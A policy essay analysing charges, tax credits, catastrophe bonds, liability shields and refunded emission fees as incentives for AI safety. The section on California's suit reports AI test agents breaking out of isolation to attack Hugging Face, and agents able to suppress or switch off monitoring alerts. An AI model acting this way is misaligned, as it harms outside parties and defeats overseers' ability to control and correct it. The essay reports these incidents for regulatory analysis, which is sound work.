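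Friedman instead proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't cover the damages, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Some US states have similar arrangements for insurance companies that fail. Riskier developers would pay larger shares, so each would have a reason to reduce its own risk. Friedman also expects developers to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on outside audits.

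Five developers with $50 billion each could together pay $250 billion of a $1 trillion loss, so the industry would take $250 million of expected harm into account rather than $50 million. But the developer that caused the catastrophe would still lose at most its own $50 billion. Its rivals would bear the other $200 million of expected cost, and they could reduce it only by persuading or forcing that developer to be more careful. That may be difficult when developers keep their most advanced work secret. A catastrophe might also make every AI company less valuable, leaving much less than $250 billion to collect.

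A developer might take more risk if it knew that its rivals would pay for harm it caused. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the others pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, so that sharing the bill never reduces that developer's own loss. To divide the bill, Friedman suggests estimating each developer's riskiness from its computing power, parameter count and revenue, but a developer could take much more care without changing any of these.

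Catastrophe bonds would raise the money from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) adapts them from bonds that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund, and the developer pays them a yearly return, much like an insurance premium. If a disaster meets conditions set in advance, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. The developer's yearly payment would depend partly on an independent index of its safety practices, so a safer developer would pay less. A developer that doubted the risk would still have to pay every year, so it couldn't ignore the charge.

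The weakness is that both the fund and the payments would be small. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund in an average year and would demand a yearly payment of 10% to 14% of the fund. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million, which is at most 0.05% of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A developer whose perfect safety record reduced its payment to zero would save $10 million a year, which is 1% of the correct charge in the example above.

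According to the proposal, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if governments required developers to take part. Investors may hesitate, though, because an AI disaster would probably also lower the value of any AI shares they owned. Waiting for a court to assign blame before paying out would be accurate but slow. Paying when losses across the industry pass a threshold would avoid disputes over blame, but it would make each developer less responsible for its own failures.

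### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that the attack did not affect its other customer-facing services. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public.

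The direct harm therefore seems modest compared with what hundreds of uncontrolled agents might have done. The attack could plausibly qualify for Weil's near-miss damages, but California is suing under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return any money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 per violation. The OpenAI Foundation and its commercial company would each have to pay that penalty.

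The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted each as one violation, the two defendants would together owe about $400,000. A $1 billion penalty would require 200,000 violations, which is conceivable only if the court counted something much more numerous, such as misled customers. Having to give up profits could cost them more, but the state would have to link those profits to the violations, which may be hard when the violations occurred in tests of models that had not yet earned anything.

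The court order California is seeking may matter more than the money, because it could change how OpenAI tests its models. A company spokesperson said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In August, the company had already said that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*). It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had reasons to reassure people besides a possible penalty.

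*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". If that is right, the threat of a lawsuit should have encouraged OpenAI to prevent the attack. The company knew states might sue, since Fortune (2026) reported in June that Florida had done so over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT. But a penalty of uncertain size, for an accident the company may have thought unlikely, is a weak incentive compared with the rewards for moving quickly.

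### Hidden incidents and moves abroad

The California complaint also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. If a government learned of only one incident in three, a $10 million fine would cost a developer an average of $3.3 million per incident. The government could triple the fine to compensate, but developers would then save three times as much by hiding an incident. A lower fine for incidents that developers report themselves would reduce the incentive to hide them.

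Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed. OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack until well after others had contained it, according to Insurance Journal. Boone reports that OpenAI later found agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A fine for each discovered incident could discourage developers from looking for more. A separate charge for inadequate monitoring would help, because an inspector can check a monitoring system before anything goes wrong.

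Developers can also move the activity that a government charges for. Faivre and Cen warn that developers might shift data centers, training or reported profits to countries with lower taxes. A tax on purchases would be harder to escape because customers are harder to move, but it wouldn't cover the training of models that nobody has bought yet. A country with many customers might instead charge every developer that sells there according to how safely it trained its models, wherever the training took place. To do this, the country would need access to evidence from abroad.

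Weil notes that a foreign developer could still owe damages for harm in a country with strict liability, but that the victims might get nothing if the developer had few assets there. Treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's court judgments would help victims collect.

### When developers leave the regulated group

A developer could escape a charge without moving abroad by splitting into smaller companies that each fall below a size threshold, or by relabeling its systems so that they no longer meet the legal definition of AI. It could also give up the regulated activity. When a charge matches the harm, the companies that quit are the ones whose activity does more harm than good. But if the regulator makes mistakes, a charge can drive out careful developers.

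*Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) shows that a larger penalty can reduce the number of companies that obey a rule. To adapt the paper's example to AI, suppose a regulator inspects 100 developers and judges each correctly three-quarters of the time. It mistakenly fines a quarter of those that comply and misses a quarter of those that don't. Complying costs between nothing and $100 million, spread evenly across developers. Before these costs and any fines, 20 developers earn $150 million each and the other 80 earn $50 million each.

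With a $100 million fine, a developer that complies expects to pay $25 million because of mistakes, while one that doesn't comply expects to pay $75 million. Doubling the fine doubles both amounts. A compliant developer with $50 million in profit would then expect to lose all of it to mistaken fines, before paying for compliance, so it would leave.

| | $100 million fine | $200 million fine |
|---|---|---|
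| High earners that comply | 10 | 20 |
| High earners that break the rule | 10 | 0 |
| Low earners that comply | 20 | 0 |
| Low earners that leave | 60 | 80 |
| All developers that comply | 30 | 20 |

The larger fine eliminates the ten violators, but it also removes 20 developers that were following the rule. This may be a good trade if the main concern is a catastrophe, but it is a bad one if the developers that leave continue the same work in another country or just below a legal threshold, where nobody inspects them.

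The regulator can avoid this tradeoff by making fewer mistakes. If it made none, 60 of the 100 developers would comply under either fine, because those that followed the rule would never be fined. The standard theory of law enforcement favors very large fines imposed rarely, since inspections are expensive. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, finds that this advice can fail when companies are free to leave and the government also rewards those that comply. The largest possible fine may then be too large, and more frequent inspections can lower the cost of enforcement.

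## Designing a payment for AI safety

Paying makes most sense when a government wants something it can't require, such as the invention of a new safety technique. Payments for safety are hard to design because developers know much better than the government what they would have done without the payment and which parts of their work really concern safety.

### When to pay instead of charge

*The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2013) begins with a simple case that favors charges. If everyone can follow a rule at about the same cost and the government knows that cost, it can threaten a penalty large enough to make everyone comply, so it never has to collect the penalty. If it used a payment to create the same incentive, it would have to pay everyone who complied.

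The difference between paying and fining developers grows when the government wants the same behavior repeatedly. If six developers each released two major models a year, paying $60 million for every safety test would cost $720 million a year. Threatening a fine of the same size would cost the government nothing if all six ran the tests, and it could repeat the threat the following year. *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2010) points out that a threat can be reused as long as people obey it, whereas a reward must be paid each time someone complies.

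*Carrots vs. Sticks* (2017) gives the extreme example of a dictator with a single bullet who threatens seven billion people one at a time. Each person obeys, so the dictator still has the bullet for the next. An agency that could afford only one major lawsuit might control several developers this way, if they knew the order in which it would investigate them. But the threat fails if people can coordinate, because they can all disobey at once and share the burden of the single punishment. Six developers could coordinate much more easily than seven billion people, so the agency would need the resources to sue several of them at once.

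Payments work better than fines when the government doesn't know what to demand from whom. A law that fined people for failing to compose good songs would punish millions without musical talent, so copyright rewards the few who succeed. In another of De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci's examples, 100 people in a province of one million have valuable information about a criminal organization, and coming forward would cost each of them $1 million. The government could offer $1 million to anyone who provides it. A $1 million fine for silence would create the same incentive, but it would also punish the 999,900 people who know nothing.

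Much of AI safety research resembles the song example. Nobody knows which laboratory, if any, will find a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its users, so fining those that don't would make little sense.

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci also favor payments when a rule burdens some people far more than others, as when a government needs one farmer's land for a highway. A government might similarly want the leading AI developer to share a safety technique with its rivals, or to delay its best model while they catch up. Paying the developer would spread the cost among everyone who benefits. The argument is weaker if the developer must delay because its own model is dangerous, since it is then less clear that the public should bear the cost.

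Payments work badly when most people couldn't break the rule. Few people can hack a computer, so paying everyone who doesn't would waste most of the money. A payment for not training a dangerous frontier model would likewise go to thousands of companies that could never afford to train one.

These arguments suggest charging developers that skip a known test and paying for research whose outcome nobody can predict. This follows the older rule in economics of taxing activities that harm others and subsidizing those that benefit others. It also makes it less of a problem if payments attract new firms, because a new laboratory that only does safety research doesn't add to the danger.

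Even a well-chosen payment usually gives some developers too much. Suppose an outside audit would cost five developers $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million respectively. If the government offers every developer the same amount, it must offer at least $50 million each to persuade all five, so it spends at least $250 million on audits that cost $150 million. It could save the $100 million difference by paying each developer only what its audit costs, but every developer would then have a reason to exaggerate that cost.

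### Tax credits for developers

Most detailed proposals to pay for safety research use the tax system. In March 2025, an advocacy group proposed a 25% credit for spending on AI security research and responsible development, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* sets out. The group planned to ask Republicans to add it to that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). To claim the credit, a developer would have to:

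- spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before
- publish its findings, leaving out details that would create security risks
- maintain a public policy on how it assesses and manages the risks of its models

The credit would expire after ten years, to prompt a review of whether it had worked. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run it and could consult technical agencies about what should qualify. The eight qualifying areas include alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values), protection against attacks, and data privacy. They also include "human-AI collaboration", or research on how people and AI can interact effectively, which could cover a lot of ordinary product design.

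Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, illustrates the proposal with a fictional developer that has $1 billion in income and $40 million in qualifying spending. Haykel describes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as the "tax-exempt portion" of the developer's income. An exemption would be much less generous than a credit. A $10 million credit reduces a tax bill by $10 million, but exempting $10 million of income from the 21% US corporate tax saves only $2.1 million, or about 5% of the spending. Neither would immediately help a developer that is losing money, because it owes no income tax. Haykel suggests that such developers could receive the credit as a refund or transfer it to another company.

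Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, who also propose a research credit, write that laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe. They write that a credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft of their paper, the credit in that draft would have covered, among other things, alignment research, testing against attacks, research into how models reach their outputs, and training staff in secure design. In the draft, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel conceded that nobody can yet measure safety precisely. They proposed starting with broad categories of spending that officials could verify, then refining them as the field matured.

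Instead of a tax credit, the government could offer grants, which let it choose projects in advance. In December 2025, Representative Kevin Kiley introduced a bill that would have the National Academy of Sciences design a grant program for safe AI research and send Congress a budget within a year, according to Congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants* (2025).

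### A baseline that rises with spending

Americans for Responsible Innovation would use each developer's spending in the previous year as the baseline, but it is unclear how. The credit could cover only the increase over last year, or all qualifying spending as long as the total has risen. Haykel applies the 25% to the full $40 million, which implies a credit on all spending. Yet Haykel also writes that the requirement prevents the credit from subsidizing existing investments, which is true only if the credit covers just the increase.

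If the credit covers only the increase in spending, the incentive almost disappears. A developer that spends an extra $1 million this year receives $250,000. But this raises next year's baseline by $1 million, so if its spending is growing, it will receive $250,000 less next year. At 8% interest, that loss is worth about $231,500 today. The developer's net gain is therefore about $18,500, so the 25% credit is worth less than 2% of the extra spending.

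In the tenth and final year, spending can no longer affect a future baseline, so the extra $1 million earns the full $250,000. This would give developers a reason to postpone research until then, a serious drawback if AI is advancing quickly.

Developers could also earn the credit by moving spending from one year to another. Suppose a developer would normally spend $100 million every year and receive nothing. If it instead alternated between $80 million and $120 million, it would do the same amount of research but collect $10 million on the $40 million increase every two years.

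Congress made a milder version of this mistake in 1981, when it created a research tax credit for spending above a company's average over the previous three years. Congress replaced that baseline in 1989.

A credit on all spending gives a stronger incentive but mostly pays for research that developers had already planned. A developer that planned to spend $40 million this year would collect $10 million without changing its plans. If the credit led it to spend $44 million instead, the government would pay $11 million for $4 million of extra research. Only 9% of the subsidized spending would be additional.

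The table compares these credits with one that uses a fixed baseline, for a hypothetical developer that spent $40 million last year and plans to spend $5 million more each year.

| What the 25% credit covers | Credit this year if plans don't change | Gain from a one-time extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Increase over last year | $1.25 million | $18,500 |
| All spending, if it exceeds last year's | $11.25 million | $250,000 |
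| Spending above a fixed $40 million | $1.25 million | $250,000 |

The fixed baseline combines the low cost of the first credit with the strong incentive of the second, but it soon becomes outdated. After five years, this developer would plan to spend $65 million even without the credit, and would still collect $6.25 million.

A credit on all spending also discourages temporary projects at developers whose spending is nearly flat. Suppose a developer spends about $40 million a year, growing just enough each year to qualify for about $10 million in credit. If it adds a one-time $20 million project, it receives an extra $5 million in credit this year. Next year, its spending falls below the new, higher baseline and it loses the entire $10 million.

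A fast-growing company may spend more on safety than it did last year while devoting a smaller share of its research budget to it. Suppose a developer doubles its research budget from $1 billion to $2 billion but cuts the share for safety from 5% to 3%. Its safety spending would rise from $50 million to $60 million, so it could claim $15 million. A baseline of 5% of the research budget would prevent this, because the developer would have to spend more than $100 million on safety to earn anything. But that baseline would also increase the reward for labeling other research as safety research.

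### Reporting ordinary work as safety work

Relabeling means reporting ordinary spending as safety spending to get paid for it. This is especially tempting in AI because developers spend much more on capabilities than on safety. If a developer spends 50 times as much on capabilities as on safety, relabeling 1% of its capability spending would raise its reported safety spending by half.

The line between the two is often unclear. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful, but also easier to sell. Tax advisers already stretch such categories. Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* argues that debugging software is research and not just repair. It compares debugging with crash-testing a car, where engineers have to find out why a part buckled unexpectedly and test new designs.

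The best evidence on relabeling comes from China. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a program that cut a company's tax rate to 15% if its research spending reached a set share of its sales. After a 2008 reform, the ordinary rate was 25% and the required share was 3% to 6%, depending on the company's size. A company with sales of 1 billion yuan, taxable profit of 50 million and research spending of 2.9% of sales, just below the required 3%, could save 5 million yuan in tax by reporting another 1 million yuan of research.

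Many companies reported just enough research to qualify. Chen and colleagues estimated that in 2011 the program raised reported research by 25% at large companies, 17% at medium ones and 10% at small ones. But companies' other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same thresholds, which suggests that some had only relabeled those expenses as research. Chinese accounting rules made this easy because they classed research as an administrative expense. Using a model of how companies choose between real research and relabeling, Chen and colleagues estimated that 24.2% of reported research was relabeled.

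They also found that a threshold can work better than an ordinary credit when relabeling is common. Companies had to apply for the Chinese program and pass a special audit, so officials could concentrate on fewer companies. With an ordinary credit, the same auditors have to cover every company that claims it. This advantage matters less for frontier AI, where auditors could examine every developer under either design but would have trouble judging whether the work they found was really about safety.

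Arbel, writing in AI Frontiers, replies that AI developers have little reason to game a modest credit. He argues that they already have very strong incentives to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert safety subsidies would be irrational, especially when exposure would damage their reputations. This is partly convincing, since a developer that can already raise all the money it wants for capability research won't do more of it because of a $10 million credit. Gaming the credit would then waste public money but wouldn't make AI more dangerous.

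A developer can relabel existing work as safety research just by describing it differently, without diverting any research. With a 25% credit, a developer that spends $1 million on new safety research is $750,000 poorer, apart from any commercial value of the research, while one that relabels $1 million of existing spending is $250,000 richer, minus accounting fees. A smaller credit reduces the reward for relabeling, but it also reduces the reward for real research.

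The government therefore has to make relabeling risky. If auditors caught one case in ten, a developer would have to lose more than $2.5 million when caught for every $1 million it relabeled to make honesty more profitable. Concern for reputation deters relabeling only if outsiders can recognize it, which is hard when experts disagree about what counts as safety research.

The Chinese estimate may exaggerate how much relabeling would occur in the United States, because China offered unusually large tax cuts under its program and enforced its corporate tax imperfectly. Arbel also acknowledges that the most serious objection to the credit is the difficulty of separating safety research from capability research, and says the full proposal includes audits to deal with it. The quality of those audits would probably matter more than developers' supposed lack of interest in gaming the credit.

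### Paying for effort or for results

Even with perfect audits, a credit would pay for effort rather than results. A developer would receive the same 25% credit for research that made its systems much safer as for research that achieved nothing.

Paying developers for safety results would work if anyone could measure those results well. AI Frontiers reports that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable overall. Suppose the government paid $1 million for each point on such a test, and a developer built a larger model that scored 75 when its previous one had scored 60. The developer would collect $15 million even if it had done no safety work, so the payment would subsidize building more powerful models.

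The government could pay only for the part of the score that capability doesn't explain. If models as capable as the new one usually scored 73, the developer would receive $2 million. But estimating the usual score requires many comparable models, and there are few at the frontier.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would require developers to publish their findings to receive the credit. This partly checks the results, because other researchers can judge whether the work was useful, and it lets other developers use the findings. However, a developer would decline the credit if keeping a discovery secret was worth more. If a $40 million project produced a technique that was worth $20 million as an advantage over rivals, a $10 million credit wouldn't persuade the developer to publish it. Developers would mostly claim the credit for findings they didn't mind sharing, including many they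 would have published anyway.

Arbel suggests using patents to reward safety inventions without requiring officials to judge them. A developer that invented a safety technique would have to license it to everyone on fair terms, but could charge a modest royalty. This would reward techniques that other companies found useful enough to pay for. It would work less well for techniques that protect only the public, since rivals have little reason to pay for those.

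Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers also makes the payment depend on results, but only after something has gone wrong. Under this plan, a developer can lose only what it has received. If it had claimed $100 million in credits before a serious accident, it might have to repay all of it, while one that had never done any safety research would owe nothing. On its own, this could discourage developers with risky systems from claiming the credit. According to Narotzki, the earlier draft also included tax surcharges on developers that created preventable risks, which could apply even to those that had never claimed the credit.

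### The orphan drug precedent

The main precedent for a safety credit is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Drug companies had neglected rare diseases because too few patients would buy the treatments. The act let companies claim a tax credit for half of what they spent on clinical trials of drugs for these diseases. Since 2018 the credit has covered a quarter. Arbel notes that regulators approved hundreds of these drugs in the decades after the act passed.

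Drug companies already had plenty of money, so the credit mainly affected how they used it. Arbel expects a credit to affect AI developers in the same way. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team but, according to Arbel, gave the team only 1% to 2%, even though the company had no trouble raising money. A credit might have helped the team's managers argue for a larger share.

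Not all of the approvals were due to the credit. The same law gives a company seven years of protection from competing versions of its drug, which can be worth far more than the credit. Some drugs would also have appeared without any incentive as medical science advanced. The credit was also expensive. When Congress halved it in 2017, its tax estimators expected the cut to save about $30 billion over ten years.

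Some of that money probably went to companies that didn't need it, because a drug for a rare disease can be very profitable if its price is high enough. The CV of Eyal (2026), who also publishes as Eyal-Cohen, lists an unfinished article titled *Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall*. The title suggests that even a supporter of the AI credit thinks the orphan drug incentive it is based on has paid some companies too much.

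Drugs are also much easier to define than AI safety. US law generally counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country, and a company must show in clinical trials that its drug works before selling it. So tax officials can check what the research was for, and regulators check whether it succeeded. As Narotzki points out, AI safety research has no comparable endpoint.

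### Paying customers and honoring developers

A government could reward customers for choosing safer systems, rather than pay for research. Arbel proposes a tax credit for businesses and individuals who use certified AI services, for example 10% off the price of each token. To qualify, a system would have to resist attacks and deceptive behavior, have safeguards against misuse, and let people understand its core reasoning. Officials would update the requirements once or twice a year.

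This credit would reach foreign developers that wanted American customers. Arbel compares it with US tax incentives for energy-efficient products, which led Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers to redesign their products. The credit would also avoid the problem of defining safety research, because a developer could meet the standard however it liked.

However, the cost would grow with sales. The government would pay $10 billion for every $100 billion that customers spent on certified services, including systems that already met the standard. A 10% tax on uncertified services would create almost the same price difference and cost the government nothing once every developer qualified.

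Lower prices would also encourage people to use more AI, just as the French car rebate led people to buy more cars. Everyday misuse could still fall overall if certified systems are safe enough, but a credit for customers does little to prevent accidents inside a developer's laboratory.

Governments are large customers themselves. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter", under which safer developers would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory procedures and access to government data for safety research. The precedent is Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government used its buying power to speed up Covid-19 vaccine development. A purchase preference needs no separate budget, but the government may pay more or get a less capable system. Developers that don't win the contracts could also skimp on safety to catch up, as in the model by Jensen and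 colleagues.

Prizes can be cheaper still. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for perhaps three organizations a year. Winners would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. Arbel also suggests a public ranking of who solves recognized safety problems first. AI researchers already compete hard for places on rankings, so the honor could influence them even without money.

The evidence that honors change behavior is weak, though. Arbel cites the Baldrige award for quality in American organizations. One analysis estimated the award's benefits at about $820 for every dollar of cost, but the agency that runs the award commissioned that analysis. Arbel also cites a US government program that recognizes safe workplaces. Its members have about half the average injury rate for their industries, but a workplace has to be safe to join, so members would have low injury rates even if the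 program achieved nothing.

Arbel argues that a laboratory can't consistently fake the achievements needed to top a ranking. That may be true when the achievement is solving a well-defined problem, but if the ranking relied on tests that track general capability, the medals would go to the most powerful models. Three medals a year might also be too many to carry much prestige if most went to the same half-dozen frontier developers. Still, a medal costs so little that even a small effect would make it worthwhile.

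### Protection from lawsuits

A government can also reward developers by removing a legal liability they already face. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a public commission license private organizations to certify developers. A developer that chose to join would have to meet the organization's safety and security standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue it for damages.

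The protection wouldn't apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so it would not have shielded OpenAI from claims over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection further, for instance to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage.

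Ball argues for the exchange on the grounds that AI is a basic technology, like electricity or the telephone. Nobody can sue a phone company because a criminal used its network to commit fraud. People could misuse an AI system in almost any way they can misuse intelligence, so a developer liable for all such misuse would face enormous and unpredictable costs. Ball also argues that judges and juries lack the expertise to decide which precautions a developer should have taken.

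The legal protection is worth only as much as the developer expects to lose in court without it. Suppose certification costs $50 million a year. A developer that expects to pay $80 million a year in damages for misuse of its models would join, but one that expects to pay $20 million would not. This could be useful because it attracts the developers whose models do the most harm. But a small company with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that in court, so it wouldn't join however dangerous its model was.

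A certified developer has less reason to exceed the standard. Suppose an extra safeguard would cost $5 million and prevent $30 million of harm from misuse. A developer that had to pay for the harm would buy the safeguard, but a certified one might not unless its certifier required it. Protecting certified developers from lawsuits therefore improves safety only if the certifiers' standards achieve more than the threat of lawsuits would have.

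Victims of misuse would bear much of the cost of this payment, whereas taxpayers fund a tax credit. Victims could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may have no money. A public compensation fund could cover the losses they can't recover, and might serve them better than lawsuits do. Ball notes that the US fund for vaccine injuries delivers about 85% of its damages to victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary injury cases, where the rest goes to lawyers' fees and other costs.

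Competing certifiers might also attract customers by being lenient. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's license, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, even if joining it were cheaper. But if several of the largest developers used the same certifier, revoking its license would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, including any that had done nothing wrong. The commission might hesitate to do that, and developers who knew this would have less reason to avoid a lax certifier.

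## Combining a charge with a payment

A payment for safe conduct attracts new firms because they receive part of it just for being in business. A government can take that part back with a charge and leave the reward for safety in place.

### Adding a fee for being in business

In the earlier numerical example, a payment of $7.50 for each unit below 10 raised total harm from 100 to 110. A firm that made *q* units received 75 − 7.5*q* dollars. If the government also charges every operating firm a fee of $75, the firm's net receipt is:

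75 − 7.5*q* − 75 = −7.5*q*

This is the same as a tax of $7.50 per unit, so the industry shrinks to seven firms, as it did under the tax, and total harm falls to 70. Each firm makes 10 units, so the government pays out nothing and collects $525 in fees.

A smaller fee partly solves the problem. Any fee above about $14 brings total harm below 100, and a fee of $40 brings it to 85.5. Lowering the baseline also works, because each unit cut from it leaves every firm $7.50 worse off. If firms above the baseline also pay $7.50 for each extra unit, the scheme is a feebate with the baseline as its benchmark. The benchmark determines how many firms join the industry, and a feebate with a benchmark of zero is a plain tax.

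*Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments* (Sterner and Höglund, 2000) describes a 1974 proposal by the economist Richard Porter. Each polluter pays a tax on its baseline emissions, then gets a refund for whatever it cuts. This removes the reason to inflate the baseline. At $7.50 per unit, a firm that claimed a baseline of 12 units and emitted 10 would pay $90 and get $15 back, for a net payment of $75. It would also pay $75 with an honest baseline of 10.

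But a firm pays as much under this scheme as under the tax, so it has as much reason to oppose the scheme. To gain firms' support, the government has to give them money in a way that doesn't affect how many of them operate.

### Paying owners whether or not they operate

Suppose the government taxes every unit at $7.50 and divides the $525 in revenue equally among the owners of the 10 original firms. Each owner receives $52.50 whether the firm stays open or closes, so the money doesn't affect that decision. Three firms close, as they would under the tax alone, and harm falls to 70. New firms pay the tax but get no share of the revenue, so they can't profitably replace the firms that closed.

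If owners had to keep their firms open to collect the money, all 10 would do so, because the $52.50 payment would more than cover the $30.60 that each firm loses when all 10 pay the tax. Harm would then stay at 83.3. The government also has to limit the payment to owners of firms that existed on a past date, or people will set up firms to qualify.

Free pollution permits can work like this fixed sum. Sterner and Höglund show that if the number of free permits a firm receives depends only on its past emissions, the firm has the same incentive to cut pollution as under a tax. The approach can also work when firms differ. *Equivalence of Taxes and Subsidies in the Control of Production Externalities* models firms with older and newer equipment, and finds conditions under which a fixed subsidy and a per-unit subsidy together achieve the same results as a tax for two goals at once, such as total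 output and total damage.

### Taxing the product and subsidizing the cleaner method

All of these schemes require the government to measure harm, which it often can't do. Fullerton and Mohr point out that a company can dump waste at midnight or cut down trees without leaving a record, whereas a sale or purchase leaves an invoice with the other party. They therefore recommend a two-part instrument that subsidizes a cleaner method and taxes the product.

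Suppose firms in the example can install the device described earlier, which costs $0.75 per unit of output and removes a fifth of the harm. The government can't measure the harm, but it can see who uses the device and how much each firm sells. It taxes every unit at $7.50, as if no firm had the device. It then pays back $1.50 for each unit made with the device, because the device prevents $1.50 worth of harm per unit.

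| Policy | Device in use | Output | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100 | 100 |
| Tax on output only | No | 70 | 70 |
| Subsidy for the device only | Yes | 103 | 82.4 |
| Both | Yes | 73 | 58.4 |
| Tax on harm, if the government could measure it | Yes | 73 | 58.4 |

Together, the tax on output and the subsidy achieve exactly what a tax on harm would.

Fullerton and Mohr found the same match in a model of toxic waste, in which companies either pay for legal disposal or dump illegally and risk a fine. A 35% subsidy for legal disposal cut dumping by 42% and produced a gain to society of $155,000, but it raised the total amount of waste by 45%. The best combination, a 64% subsidy and a 180% tax on the product, ended dumping and produced a gain of $514,000. A tax of $19.29 on each illegally dumped barrel would have had the same result if the government could have collected it. The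 product tax also raised more than three times what the subsidy cost.

The match is exact only if the government can tax all of the output and subsidize every cleaner method, and if each method works equally well at every firm. If the device removed a fifth of the harm at some firms and a tenth at others, a single subsidy rate would be wrong for at least some of them. Fullerton and Mohr argue that combining a uniform subsidy with a uniform output tax would still be better than using the subsidy alone.

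### Sweden's refunded charge

Since 1992, large Swedish plants that burn fuel for heat or electricity have paid a charge on their measured emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs and acidify lakes. The government returns nearly all of the revenue to the same plants, in proportion to the energy they produce.

In 2024, Swedish plants paid 50 kronor per kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emitted and received 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour of energy they produced, according to the environmental agency Naturvårdsverket's annual report on the charge, *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025). A plant that emitted 0.1 kilograms per megawatt-hour therefore gained 3.61 kronor per megawatt-hour, while one that emitted 0.3 kilograms lost 6.39 kronor. This is a feebate whose benchmark is close to the industry's average, so the benchmark becomes stricter as plants become cleaner. That year, 113 production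 units gained money and 302 lost it.

Emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% between 1992 and 1998 at the roughly 200 plants that were in the scheme from the start. Plants that joined in 1996 and 1997 had emission rates similar to those of the original plants in 1992, and their rates began to fall as soon as they joined. This timing suggests that the charge, rather than a general improvement in technology, caused the reductions. *Refunded emission payments and diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (Bonilla Londoño, Coria and colleagues, 2015) also found that the scheme significantly increased the use of equipment that cleans exhaust gases after combustion.

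By 2024, the emission rate was about 57% lower than in 1992, but most of that fall came before the 2010s. Total emissions fell much less. *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010) reports that the plants in the scheme kept emitting about 15,000 tons a year until 2007, while their energy output rose by 77%. This was partly because Sweden had extended the scheme to about twice as many plants.

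The refund also weakens the effect on output. In the numerical example, a charge of $7.50 per unit of harm would lead every firm to install the device, and each would then pay $6 per unit of output. If the government returned that $6 for each unit produced, the firms' only extra cost would be $0.75 per unit for the device. Output would fall only from 100 units to 97, and harm would fall to 77.6, compared with 58.4 under the tax. If there were no device, the refund would cancel the charge and harm would stay at 100. But since the industry receives no more than it pays, the refund, unlike the unrestricted payment, doesn't raise output above its original level.

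This mattered little in Sweden, because plants had good ways to cut their emissions. Sterner and Höglund estimated that a tax without a refund would have equaled less than 10% of the cost of producing energy and reduced output by only 2% to 3%. They warn that the loss could be much larger for greenhouse gases. The loss also depends on how the government divides the money. Amundsen and Heimvik (2024) compared two refund rules in *Refunded NOx-Emission Payments Scheme* and found that one could match the best possible tax.

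In return, the refund reduced opposition from industry. Sterner and Höglund judge that a tax of the same size would not have been politically feasible. The refund also let Sweden leave out small plants, where monitoring cost too much, without putting large ones at a serious disadvantage. The pulp and paper industry, which paid in more than it received, still complained and suggested a separate scheme for each industry. Its chemical recovery boilers have been exempt since the charge began, although including them would increase the emissions covered by more than 75%.

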